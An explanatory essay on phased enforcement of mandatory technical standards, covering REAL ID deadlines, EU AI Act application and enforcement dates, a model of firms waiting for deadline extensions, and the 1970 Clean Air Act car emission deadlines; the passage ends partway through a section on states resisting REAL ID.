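# Phased enforcement and tolerated non-compliance in mandatory technical standards, and what they imply for AI

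## What it means to phase in a compulsory standard

A mandatory technical standard is a specification, made compulsory by law or contract, for building, testing or running a product, document, system or process. Phased enforcement brings such a standard into effect in steps, by imposing some duties before others, covering some firms before others, or applying mild consequences before harsh ones. This can take decades. In 2005 the US Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which sets minimum standards for driver's licences and identity cards. TSA (2025), the agency that screens air passengers, gave federal agencies until May 2027 to enforce it in full. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed the main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 at the earliest.

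While a compulsory standard is being phased in, it can be law even though nobody will be penalized for ignoring it. The subject's vocabulary serves mainly to distinguish whether a standard is legally binding from whether it is enforced.

DFAT's *Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in the WTO*, a guide from Australia's foreign and trade ministry, explains that under world trade law standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory, though a standard may become a regulation if a law mandates it. HZN's *References to standards in regulations*, a page of definitions from the Croatian Standards Institute, describes two ways this happens. A general law can make the standard compulsory, or a regulation can refer to it exclusively, so that following the standard is the only way to meet the rule. If the reference is only indicative, there are other acceptable ways to meet the rule.

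European harmonised standards belong to the weaker type. The European Commission requests them and cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, but it may prove compliance by other means. Firms do not seem to find this easy, since the European Parliament and Council listed the late preparation of standards among the reasons the AI Act had burdened companies more than expected.

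How a regulation cites a standard also determines who can change the duty later. HZN explains that if the regulation gives the standard's number and date, a revised edition has no legal effect until the government amends the regulation. If it gives only the number, each revision applies automatically, so the standards body can tighten the requirements without any change to the regulation.

### Five dates

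A hypothetical case shows how the dates can differ. A country decides that hospitals, pharmacies and clinics must keep vaccines in refrigerators that log their temperature and sound an alarm when it leaves the safe range. The health ministry sets a schedule, but the rollout doesn't follow it.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts the law | 1 March 2030 | 1 March 2030 |
| Detailed specification available | 1 June 2031 | 1 March 2032 |
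| First accredited test laboratory opens | 1 September 2031 | 1 September 2032 |
| Duty applies to hospitals and pharmacies | 1 January 2032 | 1 January 2032 |
| Duty applies to small clinics | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |
| Penalties begin | 1 January 2033 | 1 July 2033 |

A duty's application date is the day it becomes legally binding. Its enforcement date is the day from which an authority can, or says it will, impose consequences for a breach. A hospital that buys a refrigerator in January 2032 has a duty to buy a compliant one, but no document yet specifies how often the device must log or how loud the alarm must be. By April the hospital can read the specification, but its only evidence that the refrigerator complies is the manufacturer's own declaration, known as self-attestation. Third-party assessment, a check by an independent accredited body, becomes possible in September,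 and nobody can fine the hospital until July 2033.

Professionals confuse the dates in real phase-in schedules too. The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms build into many systems) began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine only a year later, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The news agency report Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gave the August 2025 date as the day the Act itself came into force, but that had happened in August 2024. A law firm's note, Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, corrected widespread reports that the investigatory powers would apply in full from August 2025.

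US rule-writers have separate names for some of these dates. The 1998 revision of the Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Document Drafting Handbook* added a detailed discussion of effective dates, compliance dates, stays and delays.

Even the enforcement date can mean either when an authority gains a power or when it first uses it, which may be much later. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office had relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expected these to intensify after its formal powers began.

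The dates diverge partly because different institutions control them. A parliament can set an application date by vote, but it depends on other bodies for the specification and the trained laboratories. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates three things that regulating the most capable AI models would need: a process for setting standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a mechanism for securing compliance. A government can have any one of these without the others.

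### Staging the duty and tolerating the breach

A government can phase in a standard one duty at a time. The refrigerator law could have required the temperature log in 2032 and the alarm two years later. A government can also set different deadlines for different regulated parties, as the ministry did when it gave small clinics an extra year. Size is a convenient criterion because staff are easy to count, but it is a poor proxy for risk. A village clinic with an old refrigerator may well spoil a larger share of its vaccine than a hospital does. Phasing by risk would make that clinic one of the first to comply, and the ministry would need to know where the bad refrigerators are.

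A regulator can also treat new and existing products differently. A legacy exemption frees products already in use from a new standard, either temporarily or permanently. Suppose the ministry exempts, until the end of 2036, every refrigerator bought before the duty reached its owner. The reach of the exemption depends largely on whether "existing" refers to the individual unit or to the design. For high-risk AI systems, the European Parliament and Council chose the design. If a provider lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of that type without new obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could sell its 2031 refrigerator to hospitals for years. The EU text calls this arrangement a "grace period", a looser use of the term than the one given below.

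Finally, the consequences of a breach can become more severe in steps. From July 2033, a first breach of the refrigerator law brings a warning, a second brings a fine, and after a third the owner loses its licence to store vaccines.

The effects of these choices compound, so a standard can cover little of the stock even when no single choice looks especially lenient. Suppose the country has 10,000 vaccine refrigerators, owners replace a tenth of them each year, and small clinics own 40 per cent. In 2032 the duty applies to the 600 refrigerators that hospitals and pharmacies buy. In the first half of 2033 it applies to 500 more, including those that clinics buy. When penalties begin, three years and four months after parliament voted, the standard covers 1,100 refrigerators, or 11 per cent of the stock, and the owner of a faulty one among them faces a warning.

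Staging sets out in advance what the law will require and when. Tolerated non-compliance is a breach that the authority knows about but leaves without the prescribed consequence, whether under an announced policy or by saying nothing. Several arrangements are hard to place in one category or the other, and the useful test is whether the duty is still legally binding while the arrangement is in effect.

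An extension moves an application or enforcement date later, usually for everyone. If the application date moves, there is no breach to tolerate because the duty does not yet apply. The ministry's six-month extension moved only the enforcement date, so hospitals with non-compliant new refrigerators were still breaking the law, without penalty, until July 2033. A grace period, in the strict sense, also leaves the duty in force without penalties for a stated time, but it is part of the plan from the start. The ministry had planned a one-year grace period for hospitals, and the extension lengthened it to eighteen months. Whether the duty already applies matters outside the ministry, because an insurer or a customer may hold a breach against a hospital even when the ministry does not penalise it.

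A waiver releases one named party from all or part of the duty, normally because that party applied and gave reasons. Under a remediation plan, the duty still applies, but the party admits its gaps and promises to close them by certain dates, and the authority holds off on enforcement while the party keeps to the plan. The Digital Omnibus contains a similar but stricter arrangement. When a firm under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office may make them binding and close the case. If the firm then breaks them, the Office may reopen the case and impose a fine.

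When an authority issues a warning, it tells the party about the breach and lets it carry on. To impose rising consequences for repeat breaches, the authority must also record whom it has warned. Under "informed compliance", one of the models that TSA suggested to federal agencies, staff give the holder of a non-compliant card a written notice and let the person proceed, without recording who has received one. An agency that wanted to limit how many times a person could proceed this way would have to collect names and licence numbers and track each attempt. Keeping such a register costs money and raises privacy questions that a simple notice does not.

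A paid alternative lets the party meet the rule's purpose another way, for a fee. A clinic without a compliant refrigerator might pay a courier to bring each dose on the day of use. If the courier service works, the vaccine stays cold and the fee gives the clinic a reason to replace the refrigerator, though some clinics will keep paying if the fee is lower than the cost of a new one. Silence is the hardest form to study. Inspectors see a muted alarm and write nothing down, leaving the owner to guess whether the rule has lapsed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the authority has looked at all.

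### Four routes of enforcement

An authority can act directly on the firm that must comply, such as a hospital or refrigerator maker, by inspecting it, ordering corrections and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office has had similar powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. This route is the simplest to reason about because the firm that bears the consequences can also fix the breach, but it requires inspectors who understand the product.

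A central government can enforce a standard through states or other lower governments instead. The ministry might send subsidised vaccine only to regions whose own officials check refrigerators. US regulations call the corresponding part of REAL ID "state-based" enforcement. The states issue the cards, so they must meet the standard. Residents tend to bear the consequences when their officials don't comply, and a government may hesitate to carry out a threat that would leave patients without vaccine.

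Enforcement at the point of use means refusing a non-compliant item when someone presents it. For example, a courier might check a refrigerator's certificate and, if it has none, drive the doses back to the depot. Under REAL ID, US federal agencies refuse non-compliant licences at airport checkpoints and federal buildings, which is called "card-based" enforcement. This method reaches people whom no inspector would ever visit. It also puts the burden on the person presenting the item, who did not design it and may depend on others to replace it. TSA feared that a late rush for compliant cards would overwhelm some states' licensing offices.

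The remaining way to make a standard compulsory is through government contracts. If the public vaccination programme buys services only from pharmacies that meet the standard, the standard is compulsory only for pharmacies that want the programme's money. The government needs no new power to fine, since it can withhold the contract. But it is then both enforcer and customer, and it is hard for a customer to turn away a supplier it urgently needs.

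A standard can take effect through several of these routes at once, each with its own dates, so a statement that enforcement "has begun" means little unless the reader knows whom the standard is being enforced against.

### Four measures of success

Formal acceptance by authorities is the easiest result to count, for example by the number of regions that have passed the necessary rules or the number of states the central government has certified. Such acceptance is an achievement where states had resisted, but it may not show whether refrigerators meet the standard.

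The adoption rate is the share of regulated parties or items that meet the standard. TSA estimated that about 56 per cent of licences and identity cards in circulation in January 2024 complied with REAL ID. During a legacy exemption, the rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated across all refrigerators, for example, or only those the law already binds.

Actual behaviour covers what people do with the standard once it exists, including whether staff answer the alarm or mute it. It also includes what officials see at a checkpoint, which is a poor estimate of adoption because frequent users are counted more often. Suppose that by the end of 2035 owners have bought 3,600 compliant refrigerators out of a national total of 10,000, so adoption is 36 per cent. Of the 10,000, 2,000 busy refrigerators take twenty deliveries a month each and the other 8,000 take one. Hospitals have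 replaced the busy ones early, so 1,800 of the compliant units are busy ones. Couriers then make 48,000 deliveries a month, and 37,800 of them, or 79 per cent, go to compliant refrigerators. Both percentages are accurate, but a minister who quoted 79 per cent as the adoption rate would overstate it by more than a factor of two. TSA recognised the same gap when it warned that adoption in the whole population would probably differ from adoption among the people who need to show identification.

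The last measure is the harm that the standard was meant to reduce, in this case vaccine spoiled by heat or frost. Changes in this measure are the hardest to attribute to the standard, because spoilage might fall after 2032 for an unrelated reason, such as a new vaccine that tolerates warmth. Phasing can help with this. If small clinics come under the duty a year after hospitals, an analyst can compare how spoilage changed in each group during that year, using the clinics to estimate what would have happened in the hospitals without the standard. This comparison assumes that spoilage would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and it fails if the clinics bought new refrigerators early to prepare for their own deadline.

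## How expected extensions change the decision to comply

A firm usually has to spend money on meeting a new standard well before the deadline, without knowing whether the deadline will hold. A firm that complies on time will have spent the money sooner than it needed to if the government grants an extension, but one that waits may have nothing legal to sell if the government refuses. Governments tend to look at how many firms are ready before they decide, so a firm's decision to comply depends on what it expects both other firms and the government to do.

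### A model of waiting

A small model shows how those guesses can settle the outcome. All its numbers are illustrative. Take complying on time as the baseline and count gains and losses from there. A firm that waits gains 12 if the deadline slips, because it keeps its cash and buys the equipment later. It loses 60 if the deadline holds, through lost sales and rushed work. Let q be the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that the deadline holds. The firm waits when

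12(1 − q) > 60q

which simplifies to 12 > 72q, or q below 1/6. A firm that puts q at 10 per cent expects to gain 10.8 − 6 = 4.8 by waiting. At 20 per cent it expects to lose 2.4, so it complies.

So far q is only the firm's estimate. In practice a government can easily punish one firm that waits but would struggle to punish a whole industry, so q should fall as more firms wait. Let n be the share of firms that wait, and suppose that q = 1 − n. Waiting is then worth 12n − 60(1 − n), or 72n − 60. In an industry of 60 firms, this gives the following values.

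| Firms waiting | n | q | Value of waiting to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −60 |
| 48 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| 50 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 54 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +4.8 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | +12 |

If 48 firms are waiting, each would do better to comply. As some switch, the deadline becomes more believable and the rest follow, until nobody waits. If 54 are waiting, the other six do better to join them, and the deadline does not hold. Both end points are stable, and n = 5/6 is the tipping point between them. The same law, with the same costs and penalty, can therefore produce full compliance or none. A minister's remark that an extension is "under review" could push an industry across the tipping point.

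A harsher penalty makes the bad outcome harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. If the loss rises tenfold to 600, the tipping point moves to n = 50/51, so 59 of the 60 firms must be waiting before waiting is the better choice. But if all 60 wait, none of them expects to lose the 600, so waiting is still each firm's best choice.

Suppose the government also charges 15 to every firm that waits, whether or not the deadline holds. Waiting is then worth 72n − 75, which is −3 even when every firm waits and the deadline is certain to slip. The industry can no longer get stuck with every firm waiting, although the fee is only a quarter of the original penalty. The fee works because it exceeds 12, the saving from delay. With a fee of 10, each firm would still gain 2 when everyone waits, so the industry could still get stuck. TSA charges a roughly similar fee of $45 to airport passengers without a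 compliant ID.

A reliable chance of enforcement would work as well as a fee. If firms believed there was at least a 1/5 chance that an official would enforce the deadline no matter how many of them waited, no firm would gain by waiting.

### Why a government breaks its own deadline

The firm's comparison comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government that catches half as many of them can keep the same deterrent by doubling the fine. This assumes that the government chooses both the fine and the chance of being fined. In the waiting model, it chooses only the fine, and the chance depends on how many firms are ready.

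Becker's framework does not explain why a government that wants compliance would not simply promise to enforce. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the standard answer, which is that people will not believe a promise they expect the government to prefer to break later. One of its examples is a flood plain. Society would rather have no houses there, but once the houses exist, it would rather build dams and levees than let them flood. If people knew that no levees would ever come, they would live elsewhere. Because they expect levees, they build houses on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

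The government in this story looks ahead and is well informed, and each of its decisions is the best available given what people have already done. Its mistake is to decide afresh in each period, taking earlier private decisions as fixed. It therefore leaves out of its calculation the effect of later policy on those earlier decisions, multiplied by what they are worth to society. Kydland and Prescott showed that this omission is harmless only if one of those two factors is zero. With a technical standard, neither is likely to be zero, because governments announce deadlines to encourage early investment.

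The flood plain example is bleaker than the waiting model, because its government always builds the levees, while a government in the waiting model enforces the deadline when there are few laggards. Actual governments also enforce some deadlines that they have good reason to relax, and *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) tries to explain how. Kleit, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, started from the car fuel economy standards that Congress set in 1975 for 1978 and later years. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it only as those years began. By then the carmakers could no longer redesign their cars, and a refusal would have forced them to restrict which cars they sold.

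If firms knew that the government would always grant relief when investment was low, none would invest. Kleit avoids this result by modelling the government as two actors, a regulatory bureau and a chief executive. The bureau always wants to enforce, because the legislators who oversee its budget argued for the standard. The executive cares about the whole economy and would grant relief if investment has been low, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the bureau. The firm does not know which of them is in charge, and it plays the game twice. If it gets relief in the first period, it learns that the executive is in control and makes no early investment in the second. An executive who cares about the future therefore sometimes lets the standard stand.

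In Kleit's numerical examples, firms comply only if they think the executive is fairly unlikely to be in control. When late changes cost no more than early investment and the government values the next period almost as much as this one, firms comply only if they put that probability at 0.545 or lower. The threshold drops to 0.200 if the government gives the next period less than a fifth of the weight of the present one, as it might before an election. These thresholds depend on the cost functions Kleit chose, so they are not estimates for a real agency. The more useful result is that firms invest less beforehand when the government is known to be reasonable at the last minute.

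Kleit also found that a firm that decides to miss the standard will miss it by a wide margin. A small shortfall gains the firm nothing, because even a powerful executive would rather enforce the standard than reveal a willingness to give way. This result gives some support to the waiting model's assumption that compliance is an all-or-nothing choice. It also suggests that a regulator should interpret a near miss differently from a total failure to prepare, since a firm seeking relief has no reason to come close to complying.

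In the model, the government is certain to charge the fee, but in practice it may want to waive a fee for the same reasons that it wants to move a deadline. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, showed that an emissions tax alone may not stop firms from refusing to invest in order to force a regulator to drop a rule. Tradeable permits can, even if no permits change hands. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, pointed out that once firms have invested because of a high carbon tax, the government can cut it to lower energy prices or win an election, and firms that foresee this do not invest. They proposed a remedy borrowed from monetary policy, where governments delegate interest rates to a central bank. The published version of Kleit's paper, *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation* (1992), assigned a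 similar role to administrative procedures. A fee is more credible than a shutdown because collecting it does little damage, but somebody still has to be obliged to collect it.

### Repeated inspections and milder sanctions

A single deadline is a special case, because most regulated firms deal with the same inspectors for years. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) started from a puzzle in that setting. US environmental agencies inspected rarely and fined lightly, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. By Becker's calculation, many of them should have risked the fine instead.

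Harrington's explanation was that an agency can sort firms by their record. A firm that fails an inspection goes into a group that the agency inspects more often and punishes more heavily, and it can leave that group by complying. Because failing brings worse treatment as well as a fine, a firm may comply even when the fine alone is smaller than what it saves by not complying. In the waiting model, by contrast, weak penalties lead firms to wait. The two are compatible if the difference is whether firms face repeated inspections or a single deadline. A firm that misses a one-off deadline along with everybody else has no good record to lose relative to its rivals, and an agency that puts the whole industry in the bad group has no spare inspectors to check that firm more often.

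Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates. An agency that can only revoke licences will hesitate to do so over a moderate breach, and firms know that. With milder sanctions available, the agency can act at once and reserve revocation for the few firms that keep resisting.

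The model's certain fee would sit somewhere in the middle of that pyramid, but the base of the pyramid conflicts with the model. If the regulator first responds to a missed deadline with a friendly conversation, a firm pays no fee for the first stretch of waiting and can collect the 12 before the regulator escalates. Persuasion is a sensible start with firms that mean to comply and don't know how, but a poor one where most of an industry is deliberately holding out for an extension.

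### The car deadlines of 1970

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is an unusually good test case because it gave a few large firms a fixed date to meet a standard that none of them could yet meet. In the 1950s, Los Angeles County had wanted to require emission controls on cars, but its lawyers advised that it could not do so until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers could therefore put off regulation by not perfecting a device. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor, rejected that principle and wanted Congress to set the limits that public health required, even if industries had to do what seemed impossible at the time.

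The Act called for cuts of 90 per cent in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975 and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) gives the limits as 0.41, 3.4 and 0.4 grams per mile respectively. A manufacturer cannot sell a model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a sanction so severe that it was hard to believe the EPA would use it. If every large carmaker had failed, the EPA could have kept to the law only by halting most of the country's car production, and no administration was likely to accept the resulting unemployment. In the model's terms, q was close to zero when n = 1.

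The Act also let the EPA's administrator suspend the standards for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to find out whether they were. The agency had little information, because a legal settlement had forbidden the carmakers since 1969 to share research on emission controls with each other. Firms that stood to gain from a finding of infeasibility held much of the evidence. Two small Japanese makers, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (which made Mazdas), provided some independent evidence by meeting the 1975 limits in the EPA's 50,000-mile tests, but this did not settle whether Detroit's much larger engines could meet them.

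In 1973 the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year but imposed interim standards. Time reported that these were strict enough to anger Detroit automakers, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the decision a capitulation. In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the other two until 1981, and it relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. A firm that had planned on extensions in 1970 would have been right several times.

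Even so, the technology arrived. The oxidising catalyst, which removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from the exhaust, went into most new cars in 1975. The three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, became common in 1981. The National Research Council gives these shares of new cars and other light vehicles sold in the US:

| Model year | Oxidising catalyst | No catalyst | Three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both |
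|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | – | 100% | – |
| 1975 | 80.7% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1978 | 88.0% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 1980 | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% |

The industry's response fell between the model's extremes. It adopted the oxidising catalyst almost at once, in the year the interim standards took effect. Firms could meet those standards, so the EPA could enforce them without shutting anything down, and firms had good reason to believe that it would. The share of cars with a three-way catalyst (last column) stayed below 5 per cent for as long as Congress kept postponing the strict limit on nitrogen oxides, then jumped to 69 per cent in the year a limit took effect. This fits the idea that firms wait when they expect a deadline to slip, but does not prove it, because the three-way catalyst also needed electronic fuel controls that were still maturing in the 1970s.

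Firms also seem to have held different views of q. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, studied how the 1970 amendments brought advanced controls into American cars. According to a 2008 book passage reproduced in Hudson's *Regulator credibility*, General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, while Gerard and Lave suggested that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect the regulators to enforce the Act. This account is tentative and second-hand, but such a difference would matter a great deal, because once the two largest firms are ready, regulators can refuse the remaining firm a certificate without closing the industry, which makes the threat much easier to carry out.

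The model also leaves out firms that profit when a deadline holds. Catalyst manufacturers and other companies outside the car industry developed the core of the three-way converter, and they had a strong incentive to show that the standard was achievable. California put pressure on carmakers too. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that the technology would have developed more slowly without that pressure, so a carmaker that expected relief from Washington could not assume it was safe to stop work.

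The same carmakers faced another federal mandate that went much worse. In 1970 the road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered "passive" protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later, but it then changed course repeatedly. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the two mandates and attributed the difference to how the agencies implemented them. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise an earlier version of the argument, in which the EPA was more credible because it depended on Congress for delays, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own standards. This is close to Kleit's point about tying the government's hands, although the EPA could grant the one-year suspension itself and needed Congress only for further extensions.

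Lee and his co-authors objected that the comparison does not examine the technology itself. Airbags and catalysts may have differed in how much carmakers and suppliers had to work out together, and two cases are too few to separate that difference from the effect of the agencies' credibility. Their own study of patents from 1970 to 1998 supports the narrower claim that the emission rules induced innovation and that American firms became more innovative relative to foreign rivals.

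The government set nearly impossible deadlines under the Act and then moved them, so the Act does not prove that governments should set impossible deadlines and hold them. Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988) analysed the carmakers' behaviour as a game, and Kleit lists it among models in which the regulator can bind itself but does not know the firms' costs. Given the extensions of 1973 and 1977, the assumption that the regulator can bind itself is a strong one. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues estimate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new US vehicles now emit over 99 per cent less pollution per mile than when standards began in 1967, but much of that reduction came from later rounds of tightening. A report for the California Air Resources Board on 1975 and 1979–81, when standards tightened sharply, found only a minor effect on total car sales. But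 the industry was meeting relaxed limits on later dates, so this is weak evidence of what meeting the original limits on time would have cost.

### Paying to fall short

The 1977 amendments postponed the deadlines for cars but gave makers of heavy engines, such as those in trucks, a different option. A manufacturer whose engine misses a standard can still get a certificate by paying a "non-conformance penalty" on each one. The penalty grows with the size of the shortfall, must rise over time, and must be large enough to remove any competitive disadvantage for manufacturers that meet the standard. The EPA issues no certificate for engines whose emissions exceed an upper limit.

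Despite its name, the penalty is the price of a legal alternative to meeting the standard. A manufacturer that pays it is not in breach, so the arrangement does not count as tolerated non-compliance. It replaces a threat to close a production line, which the government might not carry out, with a bill it can easily send. Suppose one firm saves 12 per engine by falling short of the standard and another, with an older design, saves 20. If the charge is 15 per engine, the first firm complies and the second pays. If the charge then rises by 3 a year, the second firm saves money by complying from the third year, when the charge reaches 21.

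The obvious objection to charging firms for non-compliance is that it gives them permission not to comply. If the agency underestimates what a firm saves by breaching the standard, the firm will pay and keep polluting, now with official permission. A charge could also remove the guilt that discourages breaches. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reported an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, which began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness went up, apparently because parents who had felt guilty now felt that they were paying for a service. Engine manufacturers probably feel less guilt than parents do, so the risk of setting the charge too low seems more serious here.

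Competitors that have already complied may also object to these penalties. In 2012 the EPA offered them on heavy diesel engines after one manufacturer, Navistar, had chosen a different technology from its competitors and could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides. Competitors that had already paid for compliance sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the interim rule because the agency had skipped public comment. To a firm that has invested, a new option for others to pay instead of complying looks much like an extension, and the firm may invest less promptly next time. A government that wants the benefits of a price should therefore announce it along with the standard, before firms decide whether to wait.

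### When delay is the better choice

The analysis so far treats waiting as a tactic, but sometimes firms cannot meet a standard. California, for example, had to scale back its 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles when carmakers could not produce them at a reasonable price. If no firm can comply, the model's fee is only a tax, and enforcing the deadline destroys production without improving anything. A firm may also be ready before others it depends on. Catalysts needed unleaded petrol because lead made them less effective, and no carmaker could ensure that every filling station sold it.

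Haste can also produce bad technology. Before catalysts, carmakers met the 1968 to 1974 limits largely by adjusting how the engine burned its fuel. The National Research Council notes that some of these adjustments made cars drive worse and use more fuel, which encouraged people to tamper with the controls. European governments waited until new controls had succeeded in the US before requiring them. This helped them avoid some expensive mistakes, but it worked only because the US had gone first.

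An immature specification directly raises the value of waiting. Suppose a firm that complies early has a one-in-four chance of having to spend another 20 because the specification changes. Waiting then avoids an expected cost of 5. When everyone waits, waiting is worth 12 + 5 − 15 = 2, so the fee of 15 no longer deters anyone. A fee of 18 would, but it would push firms to buy equipment they may soon have to replace.

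This cost depends on what the standard specifies. The Clean Air Act limited emissions and left the choice of technology open, so manufacturers could replace oxidising catalysts with three-way ones within six years. If the Act had prescribed oxidising catalysts, it would have had to be amended first. The case for a delay while the specification settles is therefore stronger when a standard prescribes a design or procedure than when it sets a result.

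Even a justified extension affects how firms treat the next deadline. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017), which concerns power companies awaiting rulings on environmental regulation, cites the economic theory that uncertainty leads firms to put off investments they cannot reverse. A firm may wait simply because it doesn't yet know what the rule will be, even if it has no hope of pressuring the government to give way. If a standard needs two more years, one two-year extension is probably less harmful than two one-year extensions, since the second would give firms grounds to expect a third. An interim standard like the one in 1973 limits the harm further, because firms have to do the feasible part of the work while they wait for the rest.

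## Enforcing a federal standard through the states

In the 1970s, a federal agency regulated carmakers directly and could refuse them a certificate. The federal government has no such power over states when a US standard covers something they run, such as driver licensing. It can withhold money from a state that refuses to comply, or inconvenience the state's residents, but either way it has to carry out the threat against a government that answers to its own voters.

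### The limit on commanding states

Three Supreme Court cases limit Congress's power to command state governments. *New York v. United States* (1992) concerned a law that made states choose between regulating radioactive waste as Congress directed and taking ownership of it. The Congressional Research Service's *The REAL ID Act of 2005* explains that the Court objected because either choice would force the state into a federal regulatory programme. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to officials, holding that Congress could not conscript state and local officers to run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court ruled that Congress could not forbid New Jersey to legalise sports betting, just as it could not order the state to pass a law.

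One reason for the rule is that if Congress could make state officials run its programmes, voters would not know which government to blame when one went wrong. Another, which the Court stressed in *Murphy*, is that Congress would have little reason to weigh a programme's cost if the states had to pay for it. Congress may still regulate private firms directly and override conflicting state laws, including state AI laws.

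Congress may also attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening all their Medicaid funding, which came to more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The Court has never said exactly where between those two cases pressure becomes coercion.

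The REAL ID Act works differently, because its main requirement applies to federal agencies. They may not accept a driver's licence for "official purposes", such as boarding a commercial flight, unless the state that issued it meets the federal standard. A state can ignore the standard without penalty, but its residents then need a passport or some other document at the airport. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service thought a state could argue that even this amounted to commandeering, though nobody had yet brought a case.

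### What REAL ID required

In 2004 Congress passed a law telling federal officials to negotiate driver's licence standards with the states. A year later it replaced that law with the REAL ID Act, which set most of the requirements directly. A licensing agency must check an applicant's identity documents with the bodies that issued them, confirm the Social Security number and verify that the person is lawfully in the country. It must keep copies of the documents for seven to ten years and refuse anyone who still holds another state's licence. It must also give every other state electronic access to its driver database and vet the staff who make the cards. States may still issue ordinary licences if these carry a notice that federal agencies will not accept them.

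The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, estimated in 2007 that its proposed rules would cost $17 billion, of which state governments would pay about $11 billion. *REAL ID*, a critical history by Harper (2014) for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites these figures. By 2014, DHS had given states just over $263 million in grants (Federal Register, 2014), or about 2.4 per cent of its 2007 estimate of their costs.

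The Act gave states until 11 May 2008 to comply. DHS published its final rule on 29 January 2008, so states had less than four months to rebuild their licensing systems once the requirements were final. By April 2008, nine states had passed statutes refusing to comply. Montana's statute required officials to report to the governor any attempt by DHS to secure compliance, and Idaho's legislature appropriated $0 for the work. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 states that had either prohibited compliance or urged Congress to amend or repeal the Act.

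*State Opposition to REAL ID* (Regan and Deering, 2009), using a slightly different count, found that 21 states had passed a law or resolution against the Act and only seven had not started any formal challenge. States were more likely to oppose the Act if they were less populous, less wealthy or more conservative, or had a stronger tradition of protecting privacy. This pattern suggests that states objected to the cost and loss of control, as well as to what many of them called a national identity card. Advocacy groups and associations of state officials also helped the resistance spread.

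### Five years of extensions

DHS could extend the deadline for any state that gave an adequate reason, and in 2008 it offered an extension until the end of 2009 to every state that asked. Some governors refused to ask. Brian Schweitzer of Montana wrote that his state would not implement the Act, but he also described improvements the state had made to its licences independently. DHS treated the letter as a request and granted it. Schweitzer told a reporter that he had "sent them a horse" and that the department could call it a zebra if it liked. South Carolina also received an extension after its governor sent a hostile critique of the whole programme, and Maine got one a few days after the closing date for requests.

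The Act allows extensions so that states can meet its requirements. The Congressional Research Service observed that DHS was granting extensions even to states that had said in their letters that they did not intend to comply.

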